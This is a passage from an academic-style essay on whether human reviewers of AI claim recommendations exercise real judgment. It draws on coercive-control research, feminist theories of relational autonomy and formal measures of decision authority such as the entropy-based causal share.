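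Finally, there is the *target's response*. She judges whether the threat is real, she may feel afraid, and she complies, resists or does some of each. If he carries out the threat, he also sets the stage for his next demand. All of this depends on her circumstances. A man's threat to leave is more serious for a recent immigrant who relies on him for everything than for a wealthy woman with plenty of friends.

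Dutton and Goodman's model helps with two problems from the discussion of duress. Nozick's account required the coercer to communicate a claim, and A's manager may never have mentioned overrides. In the model, a coercer can communicate a demand through a history of consequences, so three bad appraisals might be enough. Nozick also left open what to say about someone who no longer considers disobeying. Dutton and colleagues observe that compliance can become a routine that looks voluntary, and that the person may not recognise how much she is complying.

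They also cite evidence that compliance and resistance can increase together. In laboratory experiments by the sociologist Linda Molm, participants who were more likely to be punished complied more and also resisted more. An earlier study of battered women by Dutton and Goodman found a similar pattern as violence became more severe. So the 20 recommendations that A overturns each month do not show that she is free of pressure.

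### Measuring coercive control

The questionnaire has four main parts. Forty-eight items cover demands, such as wearing certain clothes or not spending time with friends, and 31 cover threats, such as "Cause you to lose your job". Another 13 cover surveillance, including checking receipts and keeping track of phone calls. The last 16 cover responses, such as "Did what your partner wanted, even though you didn't want to".

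Dutton and colleagues tested it on 757 adults in and around Boston and Washington, recruited at places including courts, a college, a treatment programme for batterers and a fast-food restaurant. About half said they had been victims of partner violence. People who reported more threats also reported more fear and more symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder. Both links remained after the researchers controlled for physical, sexual and psychological abuse, but a link with depression disappeared.

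Wilson and Timmons Fritz (2021), in *Psychometric Properties of the Coercion in Intimate Partner Relationships Scale*, tested a later version of the scale on 541 people in Canada and the United States, asking how often each thing had happened instead of whether it had. Answers to the items within each part were very consistent with one another (Cronbach's alpha was at least 0.96, where 1 is the maximum). Victimisation scores accounted for 42% of the variation in PTSD symptoms and 20% of the variation in depression. When 42 students answered again two weeks later, their two victimisation scores correlated only moderately (0.62).

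In the same data, victimization scores correlated 0.71 with physical violence and 0.68 with an established checklist of controlling behavior, which itself includes some violence. The scale tracked violence about as closely as control in this sample, which raises doubt about what the scale measures. This makes the earlier result more important, because Dutton and colleagues statistically separated control from violence.

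Lohmann, Cowlishaw and colleagues (2023), in *The Trauma and Mental Health Impacts of Coercive Control*, systematically reviewed and pooled studies of how coercive control relates to PTSD and depression, and compared them with research on psychological abuse in general. Neither this review nor *Development and Validation of the Psychological Abuse in Relationships Scale* (McLindon, Brown and colleagues, 2025) can show that control causes trauma. The reviewed studies were observational, so distress may partly affect who becomes a target, or how people remember what happened. McLindon, Brown and colleagues also point out that earlier measures of psychological abuse were inconsistent about what they measured.

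### Section 76 and the Challen case

In December 2015 England and Wales became the first jurisdiction in the world to make controlling or coercive behavior a crime in its own right. Under section 76 of the *Serious Crime Act 2015*, prosecutors must prove four things:

- The defendant repeatedly or continuously behaved in a controlling or coercive way towards the victim.
- The two were "personally connected", for example as spouses, partners, former partners or relatives.
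- The behavior had a serious effect. Either the victim feared on at least two occasions that the defendant would use violence against her, or she suffered serious alarm or distress that substantially disrupted her daily activities.
- The defendant knew, or ought to have known, that it would have this effect.

The maximum sentence is five years. A defendant has a defence if he believed he was acting in the victim's best interests and his behavior was reasonable, but not if the behavior made her fear violence.

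Wiener notes that Parliament did not define "controlling or coercive" in the Act. A 2012 government definition, which had no legal force, described controlling behavior as making someone subordinate or dependent by isolating her from support, exploiting her resources, depriving her of the means to resist or escape, and regulating her everyday life. The separate acts need not be unlawful. Prosecutions were slow to come, with only 59 convictions by the end of August 2016.

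The best-known English case on coercive control, the Court of Appeal's *Regina v Georgina Sarah Anne Louise Challen* (2019), concerned a murder conviction rather than a charge under section 76. Challen, known as Sally, killed her husband with a hammer in 2010. Earlier that day she had found that he had phoned another woman. When she asked whether she could see him the next day, he replied, "Don't question me." At her trial, her sons testified that their father controlled her and told her not to question him about his infidelity, and that she had begun to wonder whether she was going insane. The prosecution presented her as jealous and obsessive, and the jury convicted her of murder.

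On appeal, her lawyers presented evidence from Stark on coercive control and from a psychiatrist who had diagnosed two disorders that other doctors had missed. The judges quashed the conviction and ordered a retrial. Prosecutors then accepted her guilty plea to manslaughter on the grounds of diminished responsibility, and she went free because of the time she had already served. Wiener stresses that the judges treated coercive control as a framework for understanding her deteriorating mental health, not as a defence to murder.

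An investigator could treat an approver's history in the same limited way, as something that may change how we understand a signature but does not excuse it. "Don't question me" sounds merely rude to someone who knows nothing about the marriage. Similarly, "You're overriding a lot this month" may sound like small talk to someone who has not seen A's appraisals.

### Five working conditions

An employer is not "personally connected" to its staff, so section 76 could not apply to a deployer. The mechanisms might still carry over. Suppose the insurer logs overrides, times each file, makes reviewers choose their reasons from a list, keeps them apart from each other, and pays a bonus for agreement. (How common such practices are is a question for field studies of algorithmic management.)

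Logging overrides resembles surveillance, but a deployer also needs the log to find mistakes and answer complaints. Who reads it and why is important. At 90 seconds a file, A's manager could read her 20 overrides in half an hour, but her 980 approvals would take him more than 24 hours, so even a manager with no bad intentions might examine only her overrides. The log also lets him mark her down for them, because he could not link an override to her if he saw only his team's total. The log doesn't affect C's decisions if she never thinks about it, and B would approve the same files without it.

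**Timed files** fit the other half of Stark's account, the denial of resources. Suppose an override takes six minutes because the reviewer has to write it up. Her 20 overrides then use two of her 25 hours, leaving about 84 seconds for each of the other files. If A corrected all 50 of the mistakes she notices, she would have about 76 seconds for each. Each correction therefore makes the next mistake harder to spot. This affects all three reviewers, including C, without any threat. Every employer has to limit the time its staff spend on a task, but a limit becomes a form of control only when it leaves too little time for careful disagreement.

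**Scripted reasons** are a weaker parallel to coercive control. Standard reasons help an insurer treat claimants consistently. But if the override menu offers only "new document received" and "system fault confirmed by supervisor", a reviewer who simply thinks the claim is valid must either misstate her reason or approve the refusal. Over several years, she might learn from such a menu that her own reading of a file does not count as a reason. The menu is much less sinister than an abuser's rules, and its designer may not have thought about reviewers at all.

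**No contact with colleagues** corresponds to isolation. Wiener explains that a victim without friends or family around her finds it hard to resist her partner's view of the world. A reviewer is far less isolated, because she goes home to other people in the evening. But she may have almost no one to talk to about her work, because confidentiality prevents her from discussing claims with anyone outside the company. This matters most for B, who might discover that she was often right if she could compare notes with C on files where the summary seemed wrong. A already knows she is right, so contact with colleagues would help her mainly if the reviewers complained together.

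**Pay tied to agreement** carries over most directly. In the model, withholding a reward counts as a punishment, so an investigator doesn't have to decide whether the bonus is a threat or an offer, as Nozick would have had to. The investigator does need to know the reviewer's circumstances, because losing £200 a month may annoy one reviewer and leave another unable to pay her rent. The bonus clearly affects A, but C might collect it every month for decisions she would have made anyway.

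All five conditions could be present in C's office and her agreement could still be her own decision. As with Anderson's evidence of power, an investigator would also need evidence about the particular reviewer.

Whether anyone has controlled B depends on how she lost her confidence. Wiener defines *gaslighting* as making a victim doubt her own sanity by breaking down her trust in her perceptions. If a supervisor spent years belittling B, he did something similar, though probably much milder. But B may instead have lost confidence because the system was usually right when they disagreed. In that case nobody has controlled her, and some of her doubt may be justified.

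### Objections to the comparison

Coercive control research is about people who live in fear, most of them women and many of them in physical danger. Wiener found that violence, or the fear of it, usually underpins the control. The women she interviewed described constant fear that could outlast the relationship, which is not comparable to worry about a bad appraisal at work. The coercive control questionnaires asked about sex, children and deportation, and the researchers validated them on people in relationships, so a high score on a version adapted for offices would have no established meaning.

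Approvers can also quit their jobs. Stark has spent much of his career attacking the question "Why doesn't she leave?", but his answer does not apply well to approvers. By his account, around 80% of battered women in intact couples leave at least once, and the risk of severe or fatal injury rises when they do. An approver who resigns loses her salary, and perhaps a visa that depends on her job, but she can normally expect her manager to leave her alone. This difference is decisive for her own freedom but matters less to the claimants, because her replacement will face the same log, time limit and bonus.

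A deployer may have no wish to dominate anyone. The time limit, the menu and the bonus may each come from a different department. For Wiener, the abuser's desire to control his victim gives meaning to everything else he does, and on that view an insurer with no such desire is not engaged in coercive control. Dutton and colleagues leave open whether behavior can be coercively controlling without intent, and Section 76 requires only that the defendant knew or ought to have known about the serious effect. By analogy, a deployer that has seen overrides fall sharply after it introduced a bonus ought to know the bonus's effect, whatever it intended. This supports holding a careless employer responsible for the effect, but not classing it as an abuser.

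Wider use may also make the term less useful to victims. Stark and Hester report that early critics of section 76 feared a broad definition would let violent men claim that their partners were controlling them. The Advocates for Human Rights' *Coercive Control* (2012) warns that laws against "psychological violence" have already led to the arrest of victims. Tolmie, Smith and Wilson (2023), in *Understanding Intimate Partner Violence*, argue that the concept can harm victims unless people also consider the social and institutional forces that trap them. Specialists have enough trouble applying "coercive control" to couples that there is little to gain from applying it to insurance offices, and it is the wrong name for what happens to A or B.

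### Mechanisms that do not depend on intimacy

Some of the research can be applied without the term "coercive control" because it did not begin with couples. Dutton and Goodman took their account of punishment, reward and surveillance from a general theory of social power that the psychologists John French and Bertram Raven published in 1959. Molm's participants were college students in a laboratory. These origins give some independent reason to expect that people in offices will also comply more when punishment is likely, and that a manager who penalises disagreement needs a way to detect it. The point about incidents applies even more widely, since a pattern will not show in a record of separate decisions, whether they concern assaults or claims.

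The findings on trauma and loss of self are much harder to transfer. Kassing and Collins (2025), in *Slowly, Over Time, You Completely Lose Yourself*, analysed questionnaires from 15 Australian women who had lived under coercive control. The title could describe B, but the study traces the women's trauma to threat and restraint, and B may have experienced neither.

An insurer could test the ideas that transfer most easily. For a few months, it could hide individual override counts from the managers of half its teams, tell the reviewers it had done so, and suspend the bonus. If A holds back because she fears her appraisal, her overrides should rise from 20 towards the 50 mistakes she notices, and the insurer could check whether the extra ones were correct. C's overrides should stay about the same, and B's probably would too, since nobody was punishing her. B might change if she could discuss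 doubtful files with colleagues and learn how often her first reading had been right.

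## Relational autonomy

Autonomy is self-government. An autonomous person acts on motives, reasons and values that are her own. Reviewer B seems to have less autonomy at work than Reviewer C, although nobody threatens either of them and they use the same AI system. Since the 1980s, feminist philosophers have developed theories of *relational autonomy* to explain how other people and social conditions can cause such differences.

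The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* explains that early feminist writers were suspicious of autonomy because they associated it with the "self-made man", who supposedly needs nobody. Later writers kept the ideal of self-government but dropped the demand for self-sufficiency. They pointed out that people learn to govern themselves from parents, teachers and friends, and that bad treatment can stop them from learning. Some of these philosophers think relationships only cause autonomy to increase or decrease. Others think social conditions are part of what autonomy is, so two people with identical minds could differ in autonomy because one lives under worse conditions.

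### Procedural and substantive accounts

Much of the debate is about the Deferential Wife, an imaginary character the philosopher Thomas Hill described in 1973. She buys the clothes her husband prefers, invites the guests he wants and moves to a new city for his career. She rarely forms interests of her own, and she counts any she does form as less important than his. Nobody forces her to live like this, and she is proud of it.

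Philosophers with a *procedural* account of autonomy look at how a person formed her preferences, whatever those preferences are. For Harry Frankfurt, it is enough that she wholeheartedly identifies with them, so the Deferential Wife may be autonomous. Critics reply that a hypnotist could implant both a preference and the person's identification with it. But many feminists like procedural accounts, which don't let outsiders dismiss a woman's choice simply because they would have chosen differently.

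Philosophers with a *substantive* account add further requirements, which may be attitudes, such as self-respect, or conditions, such as a range of real options. The strictest hold that a preference for subservience can never be autonomous, however carefully someone arrived at it.

Garnett argues in *Ghost-Written Lives* that both camps face a problem. If autonomy means rule by a person's real self, the Deferential Wife may have it, since her deference may be as deep in her character as anything else. A theorist who instead says that she lacks autonomy because her values are mistaken has to explain why holding mistaken values is a failure to govern oneself.

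### Christman on reflection without alienation

John Christman offers a procedural test that takes a person's history into account. Under this test, a desire is authentic if she would not be *alienated* from it after thinking critically about how she came to have it. Being alienated from a desire means judging it negatively or feeling bad about it. She must also be competent to reflect.

Reviewer A fails this test on the 20 mistakes that she signs off only because of her appraisal, since she knows why she does it and resents it. Reviewer C passes because she would not object to how she learned to read a file. The result for Reviewer B depends on how she would view her own past. If she realised that a supervisor's years of belittling had caused her self-doubt, she might be angry, and her deference would then fail the test. But she might conclude that the supervisor was right about her, and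 then it would pass.

Paul Benson raised an objection of this kind in 1991. He described an 18-year-old student who excels in her studies and has many friends but regularly feels bad about herself because she does not have "the right look". She has absorbed the fashion industry's standards so thoroughly that she would probably not have resisted them even if she had watched herself learning them. B is in a similar position, because Christman's test relies on a person's judgment of her own history, and the supervisor may have damaged B's judgment of herself.

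### Oshana on actual power

Marina Oshana thinks that no test of a person's psychology is enough to show that she is autonomous. Oshana holds that an autonomous person has actual power and authority over the choices that shape her life. A medieval serf lacked this power, whatever he thought of his lord. Oshana also describes a woman under the Taliban who may not support herself, has no legal custody of her children and cannot travel without a male relative. Oshana denies that this woman is autonomous, even if she endorses the rules. She writes that the Deferential Wife lacks autonomy "not because she wants to be subservient, but because she is subservient". A competent prisoner who has just left jail, however, is autonomous even if he would rather go back.

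On this account, A clearly lacks autonomy at work. She has the right to override, but her manager penalizes her for using it. An auditor could establish this from the appraisal rules without knowing how A feels, much as Anderson proposed for coercion. C's autonomy looks less secure than it did, because she cannot get more than 90 seconds for a difficult file, and being content does not give her any more power. B has as much power as C. Oshana also requires rational competence, but B's reasoning is not obviously impaired, so it is hard to see what B lacks on this account.

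Oshana is writing about whole lives, and someone with no real say over insurance claims may still run her own life. Researchers who study how people use computers draw a similar distinction on a smaller scale. *AI-Mediated Self* (2026), a review of their work, separates material autonomy, the authority to make decisions and the practical capacity to use it, from perceived autonomy, the feeling of being free. If a deployer gave A a friendlier interface with a larger override button, she might feel freer, but her manager would still mark her down.

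### Benson on a sense of worth

In 1994 Benson described a case that resembles B's more closely than anything in the law of duress. An excitable, imaginative woman is prone to emotional outbursts in public. Her husband, a physician whom she trusts, treats her personality as a medical condition and regards her as "hysterical". She becomes helpless and disoriented, and loses her sense of worth. She does not resist, because her husband's reasons come from a scientific establishment that society respects and she trusts. She can still reason well, but Benson holds that she has lost autonomy because she no longer regards herself as competent to answer for her actions.

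Nobody threatens this woman, and Benson's explanation does not depend on whether her husband wants to control her. It can therefore also explain B's case, which the law of duress does not cover, without assuming that anyone dominates B. When a file and its summary disagree, B sides with the summary because it comes from a system that her employer trusts and whose accuracy figures she has probably seen. Her reasoning may be faultless except for the premise that her own reading of the file deserves little weight.

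Benson's account does much less for A, who has no doubt that the mistakes she lets through are mistakes. C passes his test easily.

Trudy Govier and Carolyn McLeod make a similar case for self-trust. McLeod's example is Anna, who grieves after an early miscarriage. People tell women in her position that it was "a blessing in disguise", and Anna comes to feel incompetent to express her own emotions. McLeod adds that autonomy requires justified self-trust. Suppose B disagreed with the summary on 50 files last month, and an independent check finds that she was right about 30 of them. Her distrust of herself is then unjustified, and claimants are losing money because of it. If she was right about only three, encouraging her to trust herself would do more harm than good. By McLeod's standard, she would have to get better at reading files before she could have the self-trust that autonomy requires.

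How a system presents its output may also affect an approver's confidence. *Redistributing Voice and Responsibility* (2026), a paper on AI in care, reports that people can come to see an AI system as the authority even when a human keeps formal control. In peer support, people felt that suggestions that seemed prescriptive or overconfident subtly shifted responsibility away from the supporter. A summary with an unqualified conclusion may therefore sway B more than one with a hedged conclusion.

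### Westlund on readiness to answer

Andrea Westlund's test of autonomy is whether a person holds herself answerable to others for the commitments she acts on. She has to feel that a legitimate challenge is addressed to her, though she does not have to win the argument or justify herself to everyone who asks. Westlund (2011) says in *Reply to Benson, Christman, Rocha, and Stoljar* that deference undermines autonomy when it is so deep that a person hears every challenge as addressed through her to someone else.

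Suppose a claimant phones each reviewer to ask why she refused his claim. C would explain what she found in the file. B might reply that the system had scored the claim as high-risk and, if pressed, suggest that he contact the vendor. A would know that the refusal was wrong and feel that she owed him the truth, even if she did not dare to tell it. A therefore holds herself answerable, but this is only one condition for autonomy. Stoljar (2018) argues in *Answerability* that being answerable may be enough for moral responsibility but is not enough for autonomy, and A's case fits this view rather well.

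Westlund stresses that a deeply deferential person may be able to examine objections and construct arguments but not expect herself to do so. A training course on writing reasons might therefore do little for B. Overconfidence can also undermine answerability. C would fail Westlund's test if she could not conceive that she and the system might both be wrong.

Benson (2011), in *Narrative Self-Understanding and Relational Autonomy*, replies that people can hold themselves answerable only if they already regard themselves as competent and worthy to answer. Westlund agrees that severe self-doubt can destroy autonomy, but she doubts that answerability depends on any particular attitude toward oneself. The disagreement makes little practical difference for B, since she seems to lack both the confidence and the readiness to answer.

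In the same symposium, Christman points out that if people answer to others only to test their own reasons, a cleverly programmed machine could ask the questions. A deployer could try this by having software ask B for her view of each file before showing her the summary. Westlund would say this is not enough, because an answerable person feels that she owes other people a response. B could satisfy the software every day without feeling that she owed the claimant anything.

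For a decision to be the reviewer's own, other people also have to treat it as hers. Westlund argues in *Relational Autonomy and Practical Authority* (2018) that a person's authority over her choices depends partly on others recognising it, and that her autonomy suffers when they do not. By analogy, a reviewer whose supervisor quietly reverses her overrides has lost authority, even if nobody penalises her for them.

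### Mackenzie's three dimensions

Catriona Mackenzie suggests that these philosophers are describing different dimensions of autonomy. *Self-determination* means having the opportunities to make and carry out important decisions, which is Oshana's concern. *Self-governance* means having the skills and capacities to do so, which procedural theorists study. *Self-authorisation* means regarding oneself as having the authority to decide, which Westlund and Benson describe.

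A reads files well and trusts her reading, but she lacks self-determination. B has the opportunity to override and, at least for now, the skill, but she does not authorise herself to use them. C has a fair amount of all three, although the time limit restricts her opportunities too. The scheme is useful because it separates problems that need different remedies. For example, removing overrides from the insurer's appraisals would help A but not B. The scheme does not settle whether someone who lacks one dimension is autonomous overall.

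### The charge of paternalism

Many feminists object that theories like Oshana's are insulting to the people they are meant to help. If living under oppression makes a woman less autonomous by definition, others may feel entitled to overrule her. *The Feminist Case Against Relational Autonomy* (Khader, 2020) develops this objection against every account that makes good social conditions part of autonomy.

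Khader argues that oppressed people often have to choose between their own interests and those of their group. Her example is Lydia, a lawyer and a woman of colour, who straightens her hair, wears expensive clothes and takes care to seem agreeable because her colleagues might otherwise think her incompetent or hostile. Complying helps her career, but it may also help sustain the expectation. Anyone who urges Lydia to live as though she had equal opportunities is asking her to ignore penalties she will suffer. A faces a smaller version of this choice. Anyone who tells her that a free professional would override all 50 mistakes is asking her to risk her career to fix a workplace she did not design.

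Khader also worries about coercion. The usual objection to forcing people to live differently is that it violates their autonomy, and this objection is weaker if they have little autonomy to begin with. Yet people in bad situations often understand their circumstances well. Uma Narayan describes a community of women in India who live in partial seclusion and veil in public. They know that this limits their education and mobility, but they depend partly on income from a shrine that attracts visitors because of the women's reputation for purity.

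Khader's earlier work on *adaptive preferences*, which people adjust to fit their circumstances, supports the same conclusion. An example is the fox who decides he does not want the grapes he cannot reach. In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), Khader argued that such preferences can be compatible with autonomy. She also holds that people with them may still know more about their own situation than outsiders do. A reviewer who says she does not want more discretion may have adapted to a job that offers her none, but she may also have noticed that people with discretion get blamed for their decisions.

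Defenders of relational accounts have replied in different ways. Oshana accepts that her view is "perfectionist" in the sense that it includes an ideal of how people should live, and she thinks strong paternalism is sometimes justified. Stoljar replies that people need the freedom to disobey oppressive norms, but that nobody has to force them to use it. Mackenzie holds that a rational person is entitled to freedom from coercion even if she lacks opportunities. Khader answers that Mackenzie still has to explain how to weigh self-governance against opportunity, and that it would be simpler to say that oppressed people lack opportunities without calling this a loss of autonomy. Humphries (2025) has since defended accounts like Oshana's in *Defending Relational Autonomy*.

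Khader's objection is weaker for approvers, because their decisions mainly affect other people. An insurer that stops letting B sign off on refusals in order to protect claimants is not being paternalistic towards her. But the insurer could use her lack of confidence as an excuse to let the system refuse claims without human approval, even though its own supervisor caused the problem. An auditor would probably do better to report that A has no safe opportunity to disagree, or that B ignores her own correct readings, than to declare that either lacks autonomy.

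### Autonomy in one area of skill

*Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) applies these ideas to people who make decisions with the help of AI. It focuses on *domain-specific autonomy*, the capacity for self-governed action within a particular area of skill or expertise. A person can lose this autonomy in one area and keep it everywhere else. Its two components are skilled competence (the ability to make informed judgments in that area) and authenticity (the values she applies there are really her own).

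Competence suffers immediately if people cannot tell when a system is failing. A broken shovel looks and feels wrong, and radiologists learn to notice when a patient fails to hold his breath during an MRI scan. AI systems usually give no such signs and can be wrong with high confidence. Buijsman and colleagues argue that this undermines *metacognition*, a person's ability to monitor and control her own thinking, because she does not know when to question the output. C has this problem as much as B does. She studies every file, but she cannot tell which of the 1,000 deserves ten minutes instead of 90 seconds.

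Competence can also decline over time. Buijsman and colleagues cite a study in which financial professionals reported knowing less about customer data and how to do tasks unaided as they relied more on AI. In other studies, auditors who had mainly worked with support software were worse at audit tasks than colleagues with similar experience, and doctors became less confident in their ability to diagnose after relying on AI. This loss of confidence, which Buijsman and colleagues treat as a separate kind of deskilling, could produce a Reviewer B without a belittling supervisor. The studies cover different jobs and some rely on self-reports, so they do not show how often this happens to approvers.

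Changes in values are harder to detect. Buijsman and colleagues hold that a change can be authentic only if the person could in principle become aware of it. They describe an experiment in which people wrote posts about social media with help from a language model that was biased for or against it. The writers tended to adopt the model's bias, both in their posts and in the opinions they gave afterwards. Only 10% noticed the bias when it matched their existing view, and 30% noticed it when it contradicted that view. In the same way, C might become more suspicious of claimants after reading thousands of summaries that emphasise possible fraud, and she would sincerely describe the resulting judgments as her own. However, the experiment tested a single writing task rather than years of work, and Buijsman and colleagues present the long-term effect as a hypothesis.

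One of their cases is NarxCare, which predicts whether a patient who asks for opioids might be addicted to them. It screens the patient's whole history of medication purchases, which can include painkillers for a pet. A doctor who prescribes more than the system advises risks being labelled an overprescriber, losing her licence and even being prosecuted. She may hesitate even if she knows the drugs were for a dog, and her hesitation has little to do with anyone's skills or values. She is in the same position as Reviewer A, but has far more to lose.

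Buijsman and colleagues think better design could prevent much of this. A system could warn users when a case is unlike the data it learned from, or point out facts it cannot take into account, such as a vet's prescription. Professionals could regularly do the task without AI to keep up their skills. Designers could also add pauses that prompt users to reflect on their values. Buijsman and colleagues acknowledge that there is not yet much evidence for any of these measures.

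They also recommend giving people independent work instead of asking them to correct a machine. In one study they cite, the quality of consultants' problem-solving fell by 23% when a language model wrote the first draft of their reports. In a Swedish study of breast cancer screening, one radiologist and an AI system each read the scans independently, replacing the usual two radiologists. If either flagged possible cancer, the patient went for further tests. This saved work and improved cancer detection.

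An insurer could copy the Swedish arrangement by having the reviewer decide before she sees the system's recommendation and sending any disagreement to a second reviewer. This would also give the insurer the record of first judgments it needs to measure automation bias by Goddard's method. B could no longer defer to the summary, because she would not have seen it. A would be no better off if her manager began counting her disagreements instead of her overrides. Even C would need more time, because she would have to read the file without a summary.

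### When deference is reasonable

People sometimes have good reason to give up part of their independence. Calculators have weakened our mental arithmetic, and hardly anyone minds. Buijsman and colleagues think AI is different because calculators are far more reliable and their serious failures are easier to spot. But an AI system can still be more accurate than the professional who checks it, and a professional who ignored this would show little competence.

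Suppose a reviewer disagrees with the system about 100 files, and the system is right about 90 of them. If she always follows her own view, she makes 90 mistakes. If she always defers, she makes ten. But she may be able to tell which of her disagreements are the strongest. If she overrides the system only on the ten files she is surest about, and is right about eight of them, she makes four mistakes: two bad overrides and two system errors she missed. If she chose the ten files at random, she would on average correct one mistake and introduce nine, ending up with 18. Selective deference therefore takes skill, and a reviewer without it would do better to defer every time.

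Whether deference reduces a person's autonomy also depends on what she defers to. Garnett distinguishes deferring to someone's judgment from deferring to their will. A patient who follows his doctor's advice normally relies on her judgment of what is best for him. Suppose he learns from an email that she has a grudge against him and has recommended one drug to harm him, although she judges that another would be best. If he still wants to defer to her expertise, he will take the other drug. Deferring to expertise need not reduce a person's autonomy, though Garnett accepts that it sometimes can. Deferring to someone's will does reduce it, because it means treating whatever that person wants as a weighty reason to act. The Deferential Wife does this willingly, and a robber's victim does it under threat.

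For a reviewer, the equivalent of the open email might be a memo revealing that the insurer had lowered the threshold for refusals to save money. Before reading it, she could treat each recommendation as a judgment about whether the claim was valid. Afterwards, she would know that the recommendations partly reflected what the insurer wanted. If C had been deferring to expertise, she would start to examine the extra refusals more closely. B might assume that someone more competent than her had approved the change. A already defers to her manager's will, since she signs refusals she thinks are wrong.

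A professional who sensibly defers to a better system is therefore exercising her autonomy, at least at first. She has evidence that the system is better at this kind of case, and she would change her approach if the evidence changed. This fits the argument in *Autonomy and Orthonomy* that autonomy depends on being responsive to reasons. B may approve the same files, but she would keep deferring even if a check found that she was usually right. Years of deferring could weaken the sensible professional's skills until she can no longer tell when the system has become worse, and she would then have lost the autonomy she exercised in choosing to defer.

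A reviewer's autonomy does not guarantee a meaningful review, even if she keeps her skills. She could autonomously approve all 1,000 recommendations for excellent reasons, and every claimant would still receive the system's decision.

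## Formal measures of an approver's contribution

An approver who agrees with every recommendation seems to contribute nothing, and one who overturns a few seems to contribute a little. Economists, engineers and computer scientists have tried to measure how much approvers contribute. Some of their measures use only records an insurer already keeps, which appeals to auditors. But Reviewers A, B and C have identical records, so any measure based only on those records will give all three the same score.

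### Real authority as a probability

Aghion and Tirole based their distinction between formal and real authority on a model. A superior has the right to choose one of several projects, and a subordinate investigates them and recommends one. The superior has probability *E* of learning what the projects are worth, and the subordinate has probability *e*. If the superior knows, she picks the project she prefers. If she doesn't, she approves whatever he recommends, because some projects would be disastrous and she cannot tell which. The subordinate therefore has real authority when he knows and she does not, which has probability (1 − *E*)*e*.

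Suppose the claims reviewer understands a file well enough to decide the claim herself in 10% of cases, and the AI system always has an answer. Then *E* is 0.1 and *e* is 1, so each month the system has real authority over 900 claims and the reviewer over the other 100. If she disagrees with the system about 20 of those 100, she makes 20 overrides. Reviewer C also makes 20, but she studies every file, so her *E* is close to 1 and the system has almost no real authority. A reviewer with this override rate can therefore control 100 decisions or nearly 1,000.

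Setting *e* to 1 favors the system. In the model, a subordinate who has learned nothing admits it and recommends no project, whereas a claims system may confidently recommend a decision on a file it has misread.

The model also explains why a sensible reviewer might check very little, even if nobody threatens her or undermines her confidence. Suppose the best decision on a file is worth 1, and the system's recommendation is worth 0.95 on average. Finding out the truth about a file would then gain her only 0.05 on average. With a worse system, whose recommendations were worth 0.5, she would gain ten times as much.

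Aghion and Tirole find that an organisation benefits from overloading its superiors to some extent, because subordinates show more initiative when they expect less interference. This benefit presumably disappears when the subordinate is software. A claims system will not read files more carefully when its reviewer is busy, so an insurer that overloads the reviewer saves on wages but gets less scrutiny and no extra initiative.

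Aghion and Tirole suggest that researchers could measure real authority by counting how often superiors overrule subordinates, but they warn that a subordinate who expects to be overruled may censor himself and never propose what he wants. Similarly, if a vendor retrained its system to avoid the recommendations that reviewers used to overturn, overrides would fall even though the reviewers had influenced every later recommendation. With Reviewer A the bias runs the other way, because the self-censorship is hers and not the system's.

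A and B do not fit the model well. The model assumes that a superior who knows better can overrule her subordinate without negative consequences, but A faces such consequences. B may know better and still act as though she knew nothing.

### Human effort and the right to decide

*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) adapts this model to an organisation that can give the final decision to either a person or an AI. The AI finds the organisation's best option with probability *q*, without effort. The person has to work to find out what the options are worth, and she works harder if she expects her findings to matter.

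In a simple version of the model, the AI knows the answer with probability *q*. The person finds out the answer with probability 1 − *q* if the AI has the final decision, and 1 − *βq* if she has it, where *β*, between 0 and 1, is the share of what she wants that she gets from the organisation's favourite option. If *β* is 0.8 and the AI knows the answer half the time, she finds out in 50% of cases when the AI decides and 60% when she does. If the AI knows 90% of the time, she finds out in 10% and 28% of cases. Her effort falls as the AI improves, whoever decides, but it falls further if she has no authority. Athey and colleagues describe this as a temptation to "fall asleep at the wheel".

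A deployer therefore has a practical reason to make sure approvers can use their right to override. If A's manager penalises her whenever she overrides a recommendation, she may eventually put in no more effort than someone who never had that right.

The model also implies that an organisation may be better off with a worse AI. If the AI decides and the person wants exactly what the organisation wants, the organisation gets its best option with probability *q* + (1 − *q*)², where *q* is the probability that the AI knows the answer. Without an AI this is 1, because in this simple version an unaided person always finds the answer. With an AI that knows half the time, it is 0.75, because the person reduces her effort by more than the AI can make up for. Athey and colleagues add that an organisation might choose an "antagonistic" AI, whose bias the person dislikes so much that she takes care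 to reach her own conclusion first.

An insurer that deliberately gave its reviewers a biased system would be taking a strange risk with its claimants. The paper is purely theoretical, and little evidence exists to test it. *From Automation to Augmentation* (Espinal Maya, 2026) reviewed 120 papers on AI and the design of work and found only 14 with direct evidence on who holds decision authority.

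### The causal share

In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2018) proposed a measure that an auditor can calculate from decision records. This measure, the *causal share*, is the part of the variation in outcomes that the system's output does not account for, which they credit to the human. They illustrated it with autonomous weapons, but it applies to any system that makes recommendations.

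They measure variation by *entropy*, which expresses how hard it is to guess an outcome before seeing it. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit, the amount of information in the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. A coin that always lands on heads has an entropy of zero. To calculate entropy, multiply the probability of each outcome by its base-2 logarithm, add the results and reverse the sign:

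*H*(*X*) = −Σ *p*(*x*) log₂ *p*(*x*)

Let *X* be the approver's choice and *Y* the system's recommendation. *H*(*X*) is the uncertainty about her choice for someone who knows only how often she refuses and pays. *H*(*X*|*Y*) is the average uncertainty that remains once that person also sees the recommendation. The causal share is the second quantity divided by the first:

causal share = *H*(*X*|*Y*) / *H*(*X*)

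The approver's share is 0 if she always follows the recommendation, because no uncertainty about her choice remains, and 1 if the recommendation doesn't help predict her choice.

In the running example, the calculation goes as follows:

- The reviewer refuses 290 claims and pays 710, so *H*(*X*) is 0.869 bits.
- When the system recommends refusal, she agrees 285 times out of 300. The remaining uncertainty is 0.286 bits.
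- When it recommends payment, she agrees 695 times out of 700. The remaining uncertainty is 0.061 bits.
- The system recommends refusal 30% of the time and payment 70% of the time, so *H*(*X*|*Y*) is 0.3 × 0.286 + 0.7 × 0.061, or about 0.129 bits.
- Her causal share is 0.129 / 0.869, or about 0.15.

The approver disagrees with the system only 2% of the time, but her share is 15% because rare events are surprising and so add more to entropy than their number suggests. This does not mean that she decided 150 of the 1,000 claims.

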